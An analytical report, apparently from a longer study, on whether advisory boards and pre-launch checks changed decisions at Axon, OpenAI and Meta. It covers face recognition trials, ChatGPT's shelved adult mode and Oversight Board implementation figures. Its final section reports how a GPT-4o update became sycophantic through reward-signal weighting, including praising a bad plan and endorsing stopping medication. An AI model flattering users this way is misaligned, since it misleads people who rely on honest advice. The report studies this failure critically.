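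In September 2022, Axon replaced both bodies with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but The Markup found that an Axon executive vice president led it and that it advised on "a limited number of products per year". Axon's website had neither the council's reports nor its operating principles, and the old board's reports were no longer there. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good "but law needs to be a backstop".

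### Face recognition returns

In December 2025 Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith called the test "early-stage field research" and wrote that it was not a launch. But about 50 officers wore the cameras in public. The software compared the faces they filmed with two lists, one of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or otherwise high-risk and one of 724 people with serious warrants. Officers didn't learn of matches on the spot, and trained staff reviewed them later.

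Axon kept face matching off its cameras for more than six years, far longer than a company needs for a publicity exercise. Its restraint weakened as the technology improved and police demand continued. It's harder to tell whether the restraint protected anyone, because police could use other systems, and Smith wrote that Edmonton's force already had direct experience with the technology.

Axon's return to face recognition can be judged against the old board's conditions. Smith wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate", and Friedman responded that Axon should disclose its evaluations. Axon acknowledged to the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. Unequal accuracy was one of the board's main objections in 2019. The civilian Edmonton Police Commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 without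 objecting, but Friedman said that local legislators should have debated it. Alberta's privacy commissioner said that the police had failed to get her approval, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The police replied that they needed only to submit a privacy assessment, which her office received on the day they announced the trial.

Axon seems to have kept some of the board's ideas. Board members had argued that when police are looking for suspects, wrongly flagging an innocent person may be worse than missing a wanted one. Smith promised to tune the system to avoid false matches, even if that meant missing some real ones. He also promised human review of every match and immediate deletion of detections that don't resemble anyone on the list. These safeguards are common, so Axon may have arrived at them without the board's help, but they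 are close to what the board asked for.

The new council's influence is much harder to trace. In 2019 anyone could compare the board's recommendations with what Axon did, but Axon hasn't made that possible for the Edmonton trial. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding "with insights from" the council but didn't describe its advice, so the council could have supported the trial, opposed it or improved it.

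A critical fault stopped the trial's matching for a week, as Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported, and the police asked for three more weeks. The chair of the police commission said he expected the force to report on the results before doing anything further.

Axon has not yet advertised a product based on the trial. In October 2026 Axon (2026) announced the Body 5, a camera with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and 20% more battery life than the last one. The announcement covers translation, licence scanning and alerts about escalating conflicts, but it doesn't mention face recognition. As the hardware improves, technical limits will explain less of Axon's caution, and whether it sells face recognition will depend more on its management, its customers and the law.

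## Did OpenAI's well-being council stop ChatGPT's adult mode?

The council may have contributed to stopping adult mode, but the public evidence doesn't show that it was decisive. OpenAI promised the erotic feature for ChatGPT in October 2025. The council, a group of outside experts, opposed it unanimously, but OpenAI heard the objection in January 2026 and carried on. OpenAI shelved the feature in March and never released it. By then, its investors were also worried, its staff were unhappy, its models wrote about illegal acts, and its software mistook teenagers for adults.

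### Two announcements in one day

OpenAI was already under pressure over ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable people. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who took his own life in April 2025, had sued the company. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission had also opened an inquiry into how chatbots from several companies could harm children and teenagers.

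On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced eight advisers in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), from fields such as psychology, psychiatry, child development and human-computer interaction. None specialised in suicide prevention, as Ars Technica noted in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. OpenAI asked them to advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but kept the final say: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". It did not promise to consult the council before a launch, reply to its advice or publish that advice. Axon, by contrast, had at least promised its ethics board early consultation in writing.

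Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, chief executive Sam Altman posted on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults in December. He argued that OpenAI's heavy restrictions to protect people with mental health problems had made the chatbot less useful and enjoyable for everyone else (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*). Altman gave his employees no warning, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had met only once, the week before, so it can't have had much part in the plan.

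Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the post included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits on R-rated films.

The council did affect some things OpenAI shipped. OpenAI consulted individual members about parental controls before the council formally existed. OpenAI says they helped it decide which controls to build first and shaped the tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also credits the council and a network of physicians with helping on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact. But OpenAI wanted to build these protections anyway. Adult mode is a better test because the council wanted OpenAI to give up something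 Altman had publicly promised.

### From the objection to the shelving

OpenAI missed its December date for adult mode before the council had objected. That month Altman sent staff a "code red" memo telling them to put the core ChatGPT product first until the end of March, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Pushes Back ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said adult mode would arrive in the first quarter of 2026.

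In January, OpenAI briefed the council on its plans, having already decided to go ahead. Sherwood News, again relaying the Journal's reporting, described members as "furious". They warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, thinking of users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature despite these warnings.

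The council's objection became public in February, when the Journal reported that the council had asked OpenAI to reconsider the launch, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. The Journal also reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed adult mode. OpenAI told her that she was fired for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denied discriminating, and OpenAI told the Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

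In early March OpenAI delayed the feature again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now", such as intelligence and personality, and that "getting the experience right will take more time" (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). Later that month, the Journal published its detailed account of the January meeting.

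On 26 March, news outlets reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. People inside OpenAI had also discussed scrapping the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

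Little had changed by September. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, described a project that had no release date but that OpenAI had not formally cancelled, while ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual material. No launch had been reported by early December 2026.

### Twelve per cent of minors

Adult mode depended on software that estimates a user's age from how they use ChatGPT. At one point in its development, the software mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

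Reporters multiplied this rate by the roughly 100 million minors who use ChatGPT each week and got 12 million. This is the basis for the phrase "millions of minors accessing erotic chats" in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The arithmetic is right, but 12 million is the number of minors the software would have misclassified, not the number who would have had erotic chats.

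OpenAI planned to leave adult mode off unless a user asked for it, according to Gizbot's *ChatGPT Adult Mode Reportedly Launching in First Quarter of 2026*. If one in ten of the misclassified minors had asked (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real share), 1.2 million a week would have had access. OpenAI also told Fortune (2025) that it would give users the under-18 version whenever it couldn't confidently confirm their age. It isn't clear whether the 12% already reflects that rule. The rate could also have improved before launch, or turned out worse among real users than in testing.

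Other errors would push the number up. Teenagers who want erotica have a reason to imitate adults or borrow an adult's account, so they might get through more often than the average minor. A number in the millions is therefore plausible, though 12 million is not a forecast.

The 12% is the share of minors whom the software misclassified as adults, not the share of people with access who would have been minors. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time. If 100 million of them were minors and the software classified every adult correctly, it would have labelled 812 million people as adults, and 12 million of those, or about 1.5%, would have been minors. The Next Web took a reported error rate of about 10% to mean that one in ten users could be misclassified. But a rate for all users combines two kinds of mistake, and letting a minor into adult mode is much worse than asking an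 adult for proof of age.

OpenAI could let fewer minors through by wrongly flagging more adults. If stricter software let through only 6% of minors but wrongly flagged an extra 5% of adults, six million minors would still pass as adults each week, and another 40 million adults would have to prove their age or accept the teenage version. Adults were already complaining that ChatGPT had misclassified them as teenagers.

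OpenAI said its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. That's a reasonable defence of age prediction in general, but a weaker defence of relying on it to control access to erotica. Managers also knew this error rate from their own testing, so they had a serious reason to delay adult mode regardless of what the council thought. More accurate age prediction would not have resolved the council's other objection, about emotional dependence, because adults can become dependent on a chatbot too.

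### Everyone else who objected

OpenAI's engineers had trouble building the feature. They had trained earlier models to avoid sexual content, and reversing this was harder than they expected. When they used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out. This would have been a strong reason to hold back the feature even if OpenAI had no ethics advisers.

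Employees raised some of the same concerns as the council. They warned of compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chats that replaced real relationships. One senior employee left over the issue and told the Financial Times that "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Staff could have taken these arguments from the council, but could easily have reached them independently. Beiermeister was apparently fired in early January, so at least one executive had probably objected before the council's briefing or at about the same time.

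Investors had more leverage than either group. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reported that investors were also alarmed by the scandal over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI had just announced $110 billion in new investment and seemed to be preparing to sell shares to the public. The week it shelved adult mode, a document it prepared for investors listed lawsuits over users' deaths among the top risks to its business.

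Experts disagreed about how much public pressure mattered. In Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026), Jessica Ji of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, pointed to growing public pressure over child safety and mental health. Gus Hurwitz, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, saw "simply a pure business decision" by a company that didn't want to frighten investors. The two explanations overlap, because public anger over a chatbot that harms children is also a business risk.

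OpenAI was also cutting back on other products. Two days before the reports about adult mode, it announced that it was closing Sora, its video app, and at about the same time it scaled back shopping inside ChatGPT. The well-being council's remit also covered Sora, but nobody has credited the council with the closure. Sora already had users and a planned partnership with Disney. If OpenAI would close a product like that to concentrate on coding and business tools, it could have dropped an unfinished erotic chatbot for the same reason.

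This explanation fits Sora better than adult mode, though. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) stresses the shortage of computing power, and generating video takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI planned to launch adult mode with text only, which needs far less. According to the Journal, Altman had also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. A company short of engineers might still postpone such a feature, but the need to focus doesn't explain why OpenAI then asked for long-term research on emotional attachment.

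### Could the council have worked indirectly?

In January, the council's members unanimously told OpenAI in person that they opposed adult mode, and the company went ahead anyway. Their opinion doesn't seem to have changed by March, so it can't by itself explain why OpenAI changed its decision. Either something else changed, or the same objection had more influence once other people heard it.

If the council influenced the decision, it most likely did so through the press. In early March OpenAI talked mainly about priorities, although The Decoder reports that it also acknowledged internal concerns and technical problems. Then the Journal published the "sexy suicide coach" remark. By 26 March OpenAI was citing the effects of erotic chats and emotional attachment as a reason to wait, which was close to the council's argument. The remark would also have alarmed investors, because a lawyer could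 read it to a jury as proof that OpenAI's own advisers had warned it.

The timing is consistent with the council having stopped adult mode, but also with OpenAI having decided for commercial reasons and then picked the most respectable explanation. The detailed Journal report came after the early March delay, so it can't have caused that delay. February's brief mention of the council's request could have contributed, but so could the December memo, the age-prediction errors and the trouble with training.

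News reports differ in how much credit they give the council. A short Reuters item by Sriram and Agence France-Presse's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) named employees and investors as the sources of concern and didn't mention the council. Briefly's *OpenAI "indefinitely" shelves plans for erotic ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI considered abandoning the plan "as advisors warned" about unhealthy attachments. That "as" could mean "because" or only "while", so it is weak evidence that the council stopped the plan.

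If the council's objection mattered because it became public, the council had influence in much the same way as Axon's board did when its members resigned. But OpenAI's advisers didn't resign together or publish a report, and the public learned of their opposition only because somebody told a newspaper. A company can't rely on leaks as part of its review process, and it might respond to one by telling its advisers less.

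Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* named the council's eight original members. By June 2026, OpenAI's page listed six, omitting Sara Johansen and Andrew Przybylski without explanation. They may have left for reasons unrelated to adult mode.

### What would settle it

A deployment decision clearly changed, which answers the first of the five questions for judging a reform. OpenAI promised adult mode for December 2025 and had not released it a year later. The council objected about two months before OpenAI shelved the feature. But OpenAI could well have shelved it without the council, because its engineers couldn't make the feature safe and its investors didn't want it.

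The decision has lasted at least eight months, though it hasn't cost OpenAI much. Investors saw little money in erotica, and the company had more promising products to work on.

Shelving adult mode left the existing product unchanged, and ChatGPT continued to refuse explicit requests. The decision prevented whatever dependence and exposure of minors to explicit content adult mode would have caused, but nobody can measure that harm because the mode never launched. Users can still become attached to the ordinary version.

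OpenAI had missed one launch date before the council objected, and it kept working towards a launch for about two months afterwards. The case that the council stopped adult mode would be much stronger if OpenAI had finished a working version, with reliable age checks and investors' approval, and set a launch date, then cancelled within days of the council's objection. There would then be little else to explain the change.

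Internal documents could show that the council mattered more than the order of events suggests. The most useful would be the minutes of the January briefing, any written reply from OpenAI, and whatever managers read before they decided in March. The council would deserve much of the credit if the material managers read relied on its warning about dependence and earlier drafts had recommended a launch, but very little if that material dealt only with engineering time and the planned share sale. Messages from investors that quoted the advisers would support the view that the council influenced the decision indirectly, through investors.

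Some of these records may come out in court, because lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits concern much more than adult mode, so the relevant documents may never become public.

If OpenAI launches adult mode as soon as its age checks improve, without publishing research on emotional attachment, the technical and commercial explanations will look stronger. If it has a safe, profitable version ready but doesn't release it because the research supports the council's warning, that would be much better evidence of the council's influence than anything that happened in March.

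## How much has Meta's Oversight Board changed on Meta's platforms?

Meta must obey its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts and reply publicly to the board's broader advice, whereas OpenAI heard its well-being council's objection in private and didn't have to answer it. In five years the Oversight Board has persuaded Meta to change dozens of rules and enforcement practices. It has had much less influence when Meta had strong reasons of its own to change course, and it has no say over product launches.

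### What the board can decide

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the board in 2018. The company was facing anger over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which exposed millions of users' personal data, and over hate speech on Facebook during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar. The board chose its first cases in October 2020. Its 21 members judge Meta's decisions against both the company's own rules and international human rights law, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the board's report on its first five years.

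A case usually begins when a user loses an appeal to Meta and turns to the board. The board selects a few cases, questions Meta, invites public comments and decides whether the post should stay up. Meta complies within seven days. It also acts on identical posts in the same context when technically able to, according to its *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026).

In 2024 the board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). At about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, rulings alone can correct only a tiny fraction of Meta's mistakes. To help other users, the board also recommends changes, such as rewriting a rule or telling people why Meta removed their posts. Meta has 60 days to respond publicly to these recommendations and can reject them.

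The board sometimes gets Meta to change a feature after launch, but it acknowledged in its five-year report that it had found ways to improve only "a limited number of Meta's products". It has no vote on whether Meta releases an AI model, how Meta's chatbots behave with teenagers or what the company's internal risk reviewers approve.

Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already put in, but it doesn't have to add more. It committed $130 million in 2020, $150 million in 2022 and, from 2024, at least $30 million a year for three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

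Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop paying after 2028, according to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*. Platformer's sources attributed this to shifting priorities and budget pressures, not retaliation for criticism. In May 2026, Meta publicly committed to funding the board through 2028. But Quartz (2026), citing Engadget, reported that Meta had transferred only half of the already reduced funding for 2028.

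### Three quarters or one third?

The board's five-year report claims that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. Its annual report gives almost the same figure, 74% of 317, but with a much looser definition. That 74% covers recommendations that Meta had implemented, was still working on or described as things it already did. The annual report also breaks down the recommendations by their status in August 2025:

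| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta reports implementation or existing work, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after a feasibility assessment | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

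The figures have two minor discrepancies. The table's rows add up to 315 recommendations, not 317. The other two may have been awaiting Meta's first reply, a category that appears in the Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* but not in this table. The first four rows come to 77%, slightly more than the 74% in the text.

The bigger problem is that published information confirms full or partial implementation of only 107 recommendations, about a third. Even if all of Meta's unproven reports were also true, Meta would have had to finish more than 80 other recommendations in four months to reach 75% by December 2025, when the five-year report came out. The 75% therefore almost certainly includes unfinished work.

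A third is a cautious minimum, because Meta may have made changes that outsiders can't verify. The confirmed share is also up from about 29% a year earlier, a figure calculated from the year-on-year changes in the annual report. Over the same period, the number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26.

Meta's own figure is higher still. By the end of 2025, it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of 326 recommendations, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A promise to consider a change counts as much as a finished one. For example, the board had asked Meta to compare professional fact-checking with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts. That recommendation counts towards the 80%, although Meta was still assessing whether the comparison was feasible.

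A recommendation that Meta marks "complete" may not have met the board's test. The board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, an older tool for tracking posts, to get quick access to its replacement. It asked for a list of former users and evidence that Meta had admitted at least 75% of them within three weeks. Meta refused to share the list, pointed to a new application portal and marked the recommendation complete. The board also asked for a survey in which at least 75% of researchers said they could continue their work with the new tool. Meta described improvements to the tool, cited no survey and marked that recommendation complete too. Meta did label both "implementing in part", but counting completed recommendations would still overstate how much it had done.

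The board's method is better because the board looks for published proof and sets specific tests. Outsiders can also compare its advice with Meta's reply, which they can't do with the private advice of OpenAI's well-being council or Axon's new council. But every percentage counts a minor clarification the same as a new rule for billions of users.

### What changed for users

The board's evidence includes assessments of what happened after Meta acted on a recommendation. By October 2025 Meta had listed 12 of these, most based on its own internal data. That is few compared with more than 300 recommendations, and the sample is probably not typical.

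In 2022, Iranian protesters used the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to" or "down with" the country's supreme leader. Meta had treated it as a threat. The board argued it was political rhetoric, and Meta agreed to allow it during the protests. Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29%, measured across the same pages, groups and accounts.

Because Meta tracked the same accounts, the increase can't have come only from new users. But there was no control group, so we can't separate the effect of the rule change from that of the protests, which would also have affected how often people used the slogan. Meta could have checked whether the same accounts also posted more of other protest slogans that it had never restricted. If use of those slogans had also risen by 29%, the rule change would explain little of the increase.

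The board's figure for "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", has the same weakness. Meta used to remove posts that applied the word to people it had designated as dangerous, and the word led to more removals than any other. The board's data team compared March to August 2024, before the new rule, with October 2024 to April 2025. The number of posts a day that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%.

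The team used 31,498 posts. If these were all the qualifying posts from both periods, the number rose from about 72 a day to about 86. Fourteen extra posts a day isn't many, though each reached a large audience. The second period also included Israel's ground war in Lebanon and the killing of Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, which would lead people to write about martyrs under any rule. Allowing a word that Meta used to remove should increase its use, so the direction of the change is believable, but the 19.5% is not a reliable estimate of how much the rule contributed.

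Meta's notices to first-time rule-breakers are easier to judge. Since early 2025, users who commit a less serious violation for the first time have been able to complete a short educational exercise instead of receiving a strike, which can lead to account restrictions. In three months, more than 7.8 million people opened the notice and nearly 3 million began the exercise. More than 80% of those on Facebook and 85% of those on Instagram finished it, so well over 2 million people avoided a strike.

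The board can reasonably count those avoided strikes without a control group because finishing the exercise cancels the strike, although a few users might have won an appeal instead. It can't tell from these numbers whether the exercise made anyone less likely to break the rules again. Meta could find out by offering the exercise to a random half of eligible users and comparing later violations between the two groups. The recommendation came from the board's first policy advisory opinion, but Meta introduced the notices just as it was reducing enforcement for its own reasons, so it may have had other motives for adopting them.

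AI labels are the board's most visible effect on Meta's products. The board recommended labelling after a case about an altered video of President Biden, and Meta began labelling AI-generated and altered content in May 2024. Over 29 days that October, people viewed more than 360 million labelled items on Facebook and 330 million on Instagram. They clicked for more information on about 1.7% of the Facebook items and 3.9% of the Instagram items.

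These figures show that Meta built the feature and used it widely. They don't show how much AI content went unlabelled or whether the labels stopped anyone from being fooled. Most people could understand a label without clicking it, so the low click rates aren't evidence that the labels failed. Researchers could run a controlled test of the labels by showing viewers the same deepfake with or without one and asking whether they believed it. Meta might have introduced labels even without the board, because the European Union adopted disclosure rules for deepfakes in 2024.

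Comparisons over time are more convincing when they measure something that Meta controls. The board made 32 recommendations about cross-check, a programme that gave posts by high-profile users extra review before Meta removed them. Harmful posts could stay up for weeks or months while they waited. For 90% of review tasks created in the first half of 2023, Meta took 96% less time to reach a result than in the previous six months. World events can't easily explain such a large fall. But the figure leaves out the other 10% of tasks, which may include the worst delays. A whistleblower had also embarrassed Meta by revealing the programme before the board made its recommendations, and that may also have pushed Meta to speed up reviews.

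Meta also became faster at handling warnings from its Trusted Partners, a network of outside groups that report dangerous content. It resolved 81% of their cases within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier, while receiving four times as much content. It has also become somewhat more open about government requests. Over a year, the rate at which it notified users about removals that followed formal government reports rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

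### The overhaul that Meta didn't discuss

In January 2025 Meta announced it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes. It also stopped proactively scanning for less severe violations and loosened its hateful speech rules. Users could now call gay people mentally ill or refer to women as "household objects or property", according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the old approach had produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship".

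Meta didn't consult the board before making the changes, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US poses 'significant' risks*. Board members criticised the changes as hasty, and in April they made 17 recommendations, including better enforcement of the rules on bullying and harassment.

All of the implementation percentages cover only what Meta does with the board's proposals, so they leave out changes that Meta makes on its own, such as the overhaul. A company could adopt three quarters of its board's proposals and still move in the opposite direction overall if its own decisions had larger effects.

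The board and Zuckerberg agreed that Meta removed too much legitimate speech. The board had complained about this for years, and several of its measured successes, including the Iranian slogan and "shaheed", involved removing less. Meta could accept that advice more easily because leaving posts up takes less work than finding and judging them. Stricter enforcement costs money and angers the people whose posts are removed. Cross-check is a partial exception, since the board persuaded Meta to act faster against its most powerful users.

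### Community Notes abroad

Meta asked the board for advice before taking Community Notes to other countries, and this is the closest the board has come to a deployment decision. However, Meta had already planned the expansion and asked only which factors should decide whether to leave a country out, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Provides Country-Level Factors to Guide Community Notes Rollout*.

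The board had some reason to doubt that Community Notes could replace fact-checkers. Meta said in September 2025 that it had published just 6% of the more than 15,000 notes American users had written, Engadget reported in *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in (a little)*. The board accepted in its March 2026 opinion that notes could improve online discussion if they were fast, numerous and hard to manipulate. It warned of serious harm in repressive countries, during some elections and in crises, and recommended withholding the feature where there was conflict or high polarisation. Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO* that it already tracked many of the factors the board had listed.

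Six months later, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina, El Salvador and Venezuela (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*). Venezuela is a surprising choice because the Oversight Board had cited the country as an example of a crisis in 2026, in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*.

Meta has not yet completely ignored the advice, though. It said it would not publish the notes or move away from fact-checkers until a later full launch, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America*. The board's co-chairs responded to the test in a public statement on 10 September (Oversight Board, 2026). They urged Meta to keep professional fact-checkers alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community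 Notes* (2026).

If Meta either drops Venezuela from the full launch or keeps its fact-checkers, and cites the board's opinion, that will be good evidence that the board changed what Meta shipped. So far, nobody outside Meta knows whether the list of 16 countries would have been different without the board.

### Deepfakes after the labels

The board kept criticizing Meta's handling of AI content after Meta introduced the AI labels. In mid-2025 it called Meta's inconsistent enforcement "incoherent and unjustifiable" (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). In March 2026 it asked for separate rules on AI-generated content. In September it ordered Meta to remove two more deepfakes and called the company's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*).

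One of the videos showed a Labour councillor in Scotland appearing to excuse rape by refugees, which she had never done. A Facebook user posted it in November 2025. The councillor and another person reported it, and both appealed when Meta left it up, but no human reviewer looked at it. When the board raised the case, Meta decided that the video broke no rules and didn't need an AI label, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026).

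A majority of the board found that the video was hate speech against refugees and said that, if it had stayed up, it should have carried a "High Risk AI" label. Some members disagreed that it was hate speech, arguing that it attacked the politician's supposed views and deserved more protection as political speech. Others thought the potential harm justified removing it as misinformation, partly because Meta applies few AI labels in practice.

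The ruling was binding, but it came ten months after the video appeared. By then the video and the album containing it had more than 5,000 views. Most of the harm from a deepfake probably happens in the first few days, so removing it that late does little for the person it depicts. The board's nine recommendations from the two cases could help more people than the rulings if they led Meta to review such reports promptly, but Meta is free to refuse them.

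Labelling therefore counts as both one of the board's main achievements and part of the system the board now calls inadequate. Meta adopted the recommended measure, but its enforcement did not keep up as deepfakes improved and spread. This resembles the gap Bromley and Powell described between following a policy and achieving its purpose.

Meta told the Oversight Board in June 2025 that it had created a recommended framework for protecting elections, but the board hadn't yet seen it in use. In October 2026 the board criticised a series of moderation failures involving political accounts in the United States and Brazil, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026). The framework didn't prevent these failures, though they might have been worse without it.

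### A board for AI companies?

The board's founders hoped that other social media companies would join it or copy it, but none had by the end of 2025. The board has since turned its attention to AI developers, and in July 2026 it published tests of whether ten models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta, restricted users' free expression. No company other than Meta had publicly shown interest in working with the board, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*.

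When Meta renewed the Oversight Board's funding, the Board offered to share its lessons with AI developers. Board members argue that many harms from generative AI resemble ones they have already dealt with on social media. They also believe that human rights law gives companies a consistent standard to apply across countries, and that developers would benefit from independent advice while designing a product. The Board's experience supports part of this argument. It has published reasoned decisions for years, obtained information Meta would not otherwise have released, and criticised the company that pays for it.

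Deciding whether a post should stay up is very different from deciding whether a company should release an AI model. A post already exists, so the board can read it, learn what happened and order its removal at almost no cost to Meta. Before a model is released, reviewers have to predict how it will behave in millions of conversations. They need technical tests and people who can interpret them, and delaying the release could cost the company a lot of revenue. If the company lets anyone download the model, it can't recall the copies afterwards.

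The board also depends on people noticing a problem and appealing. The Scottish councillor could report the fake video because it was public. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, and a user who enjoys its flattery or has become dependent on it may see nothing to complain about. Even a successful appeal would settle only one answer, and the model could answer the next person differently.

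Some of the board's methods would transfer more easily to AI companies. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* (2025) describes a pilot, planned to start in 2026, in which the board would review Meta's decisions to penalise whole accounts. AI companies also ban users and restrict accounts, and an outside board could hear appeals against those decisions in much the same way. To influence a launch, however, an outside board would need access to unreleased products and test results, and either the power to delay a release or the right to an answer before the release date. The Oversight Board doesn't have those rights at Meta.

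Meta's duty to reply publicly to the board might be the most useful part of the arrangement for AI companies to copy. If OpenAI had been required to publish a reply to its well-being council's January 2026 objection to adult mode within 60 days, it would have had to defend the plan or change it by March.

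## Did new checks before launch prevent repeat failures?

Meta's Oversight Board mostly deals with posts the public has already seen. A check before release could prevent the harm, and the simplest way to judge such a check is to see whether the company later shipped the same kind of failure. OpenAI, xAI and Google all promised new checks after embarrassing failures in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's figures show less flattery after the company added a test for it, but OpenAI shipped a closely related problem three months after its promises. xAI had worse failures than the one its checks were meant to prevent. Google brought back images of people without the original problem, but another of its AI features went wrong within weeks of its new launch rules.

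A new check can catch a failure before release, but it can also miss one, often because it covers a different problem. In other cases, the company measures the problem and releases the product anyway. The test worked in those cases, and the remaining question is why managers accepted the result.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

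Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on expected thumbs-up ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If training uses only the main signal, the honest answer wins by 8 to 6. If thumbs-up ratings make up 40% of the total, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. The flattering answer wins whenever the ratings' share is above one third. Three changes that each effectively added 15 percentage points to that share would pass if tested separately, but together they would bring it to 45% and train the model to flatter.

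The finished model did well in automated tests, and users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly "off", though they were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery. Managers chose to rely on the automated and A/B test results over the expert testers' impressions.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a published description of how its models should behave, already included a rule against sycophancy, but no test in the release process enforced it.

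OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), users reported that ChatGPT had praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick" and endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version of the model.

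### What OpenAI promised

The company's first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback, and to let users choose between several personalities. Its longer account on 2 May added changes to the release process:

- Reviewers would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
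- Sycophancy tests would become part of the process.
- Hands-on testers' impressions would count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
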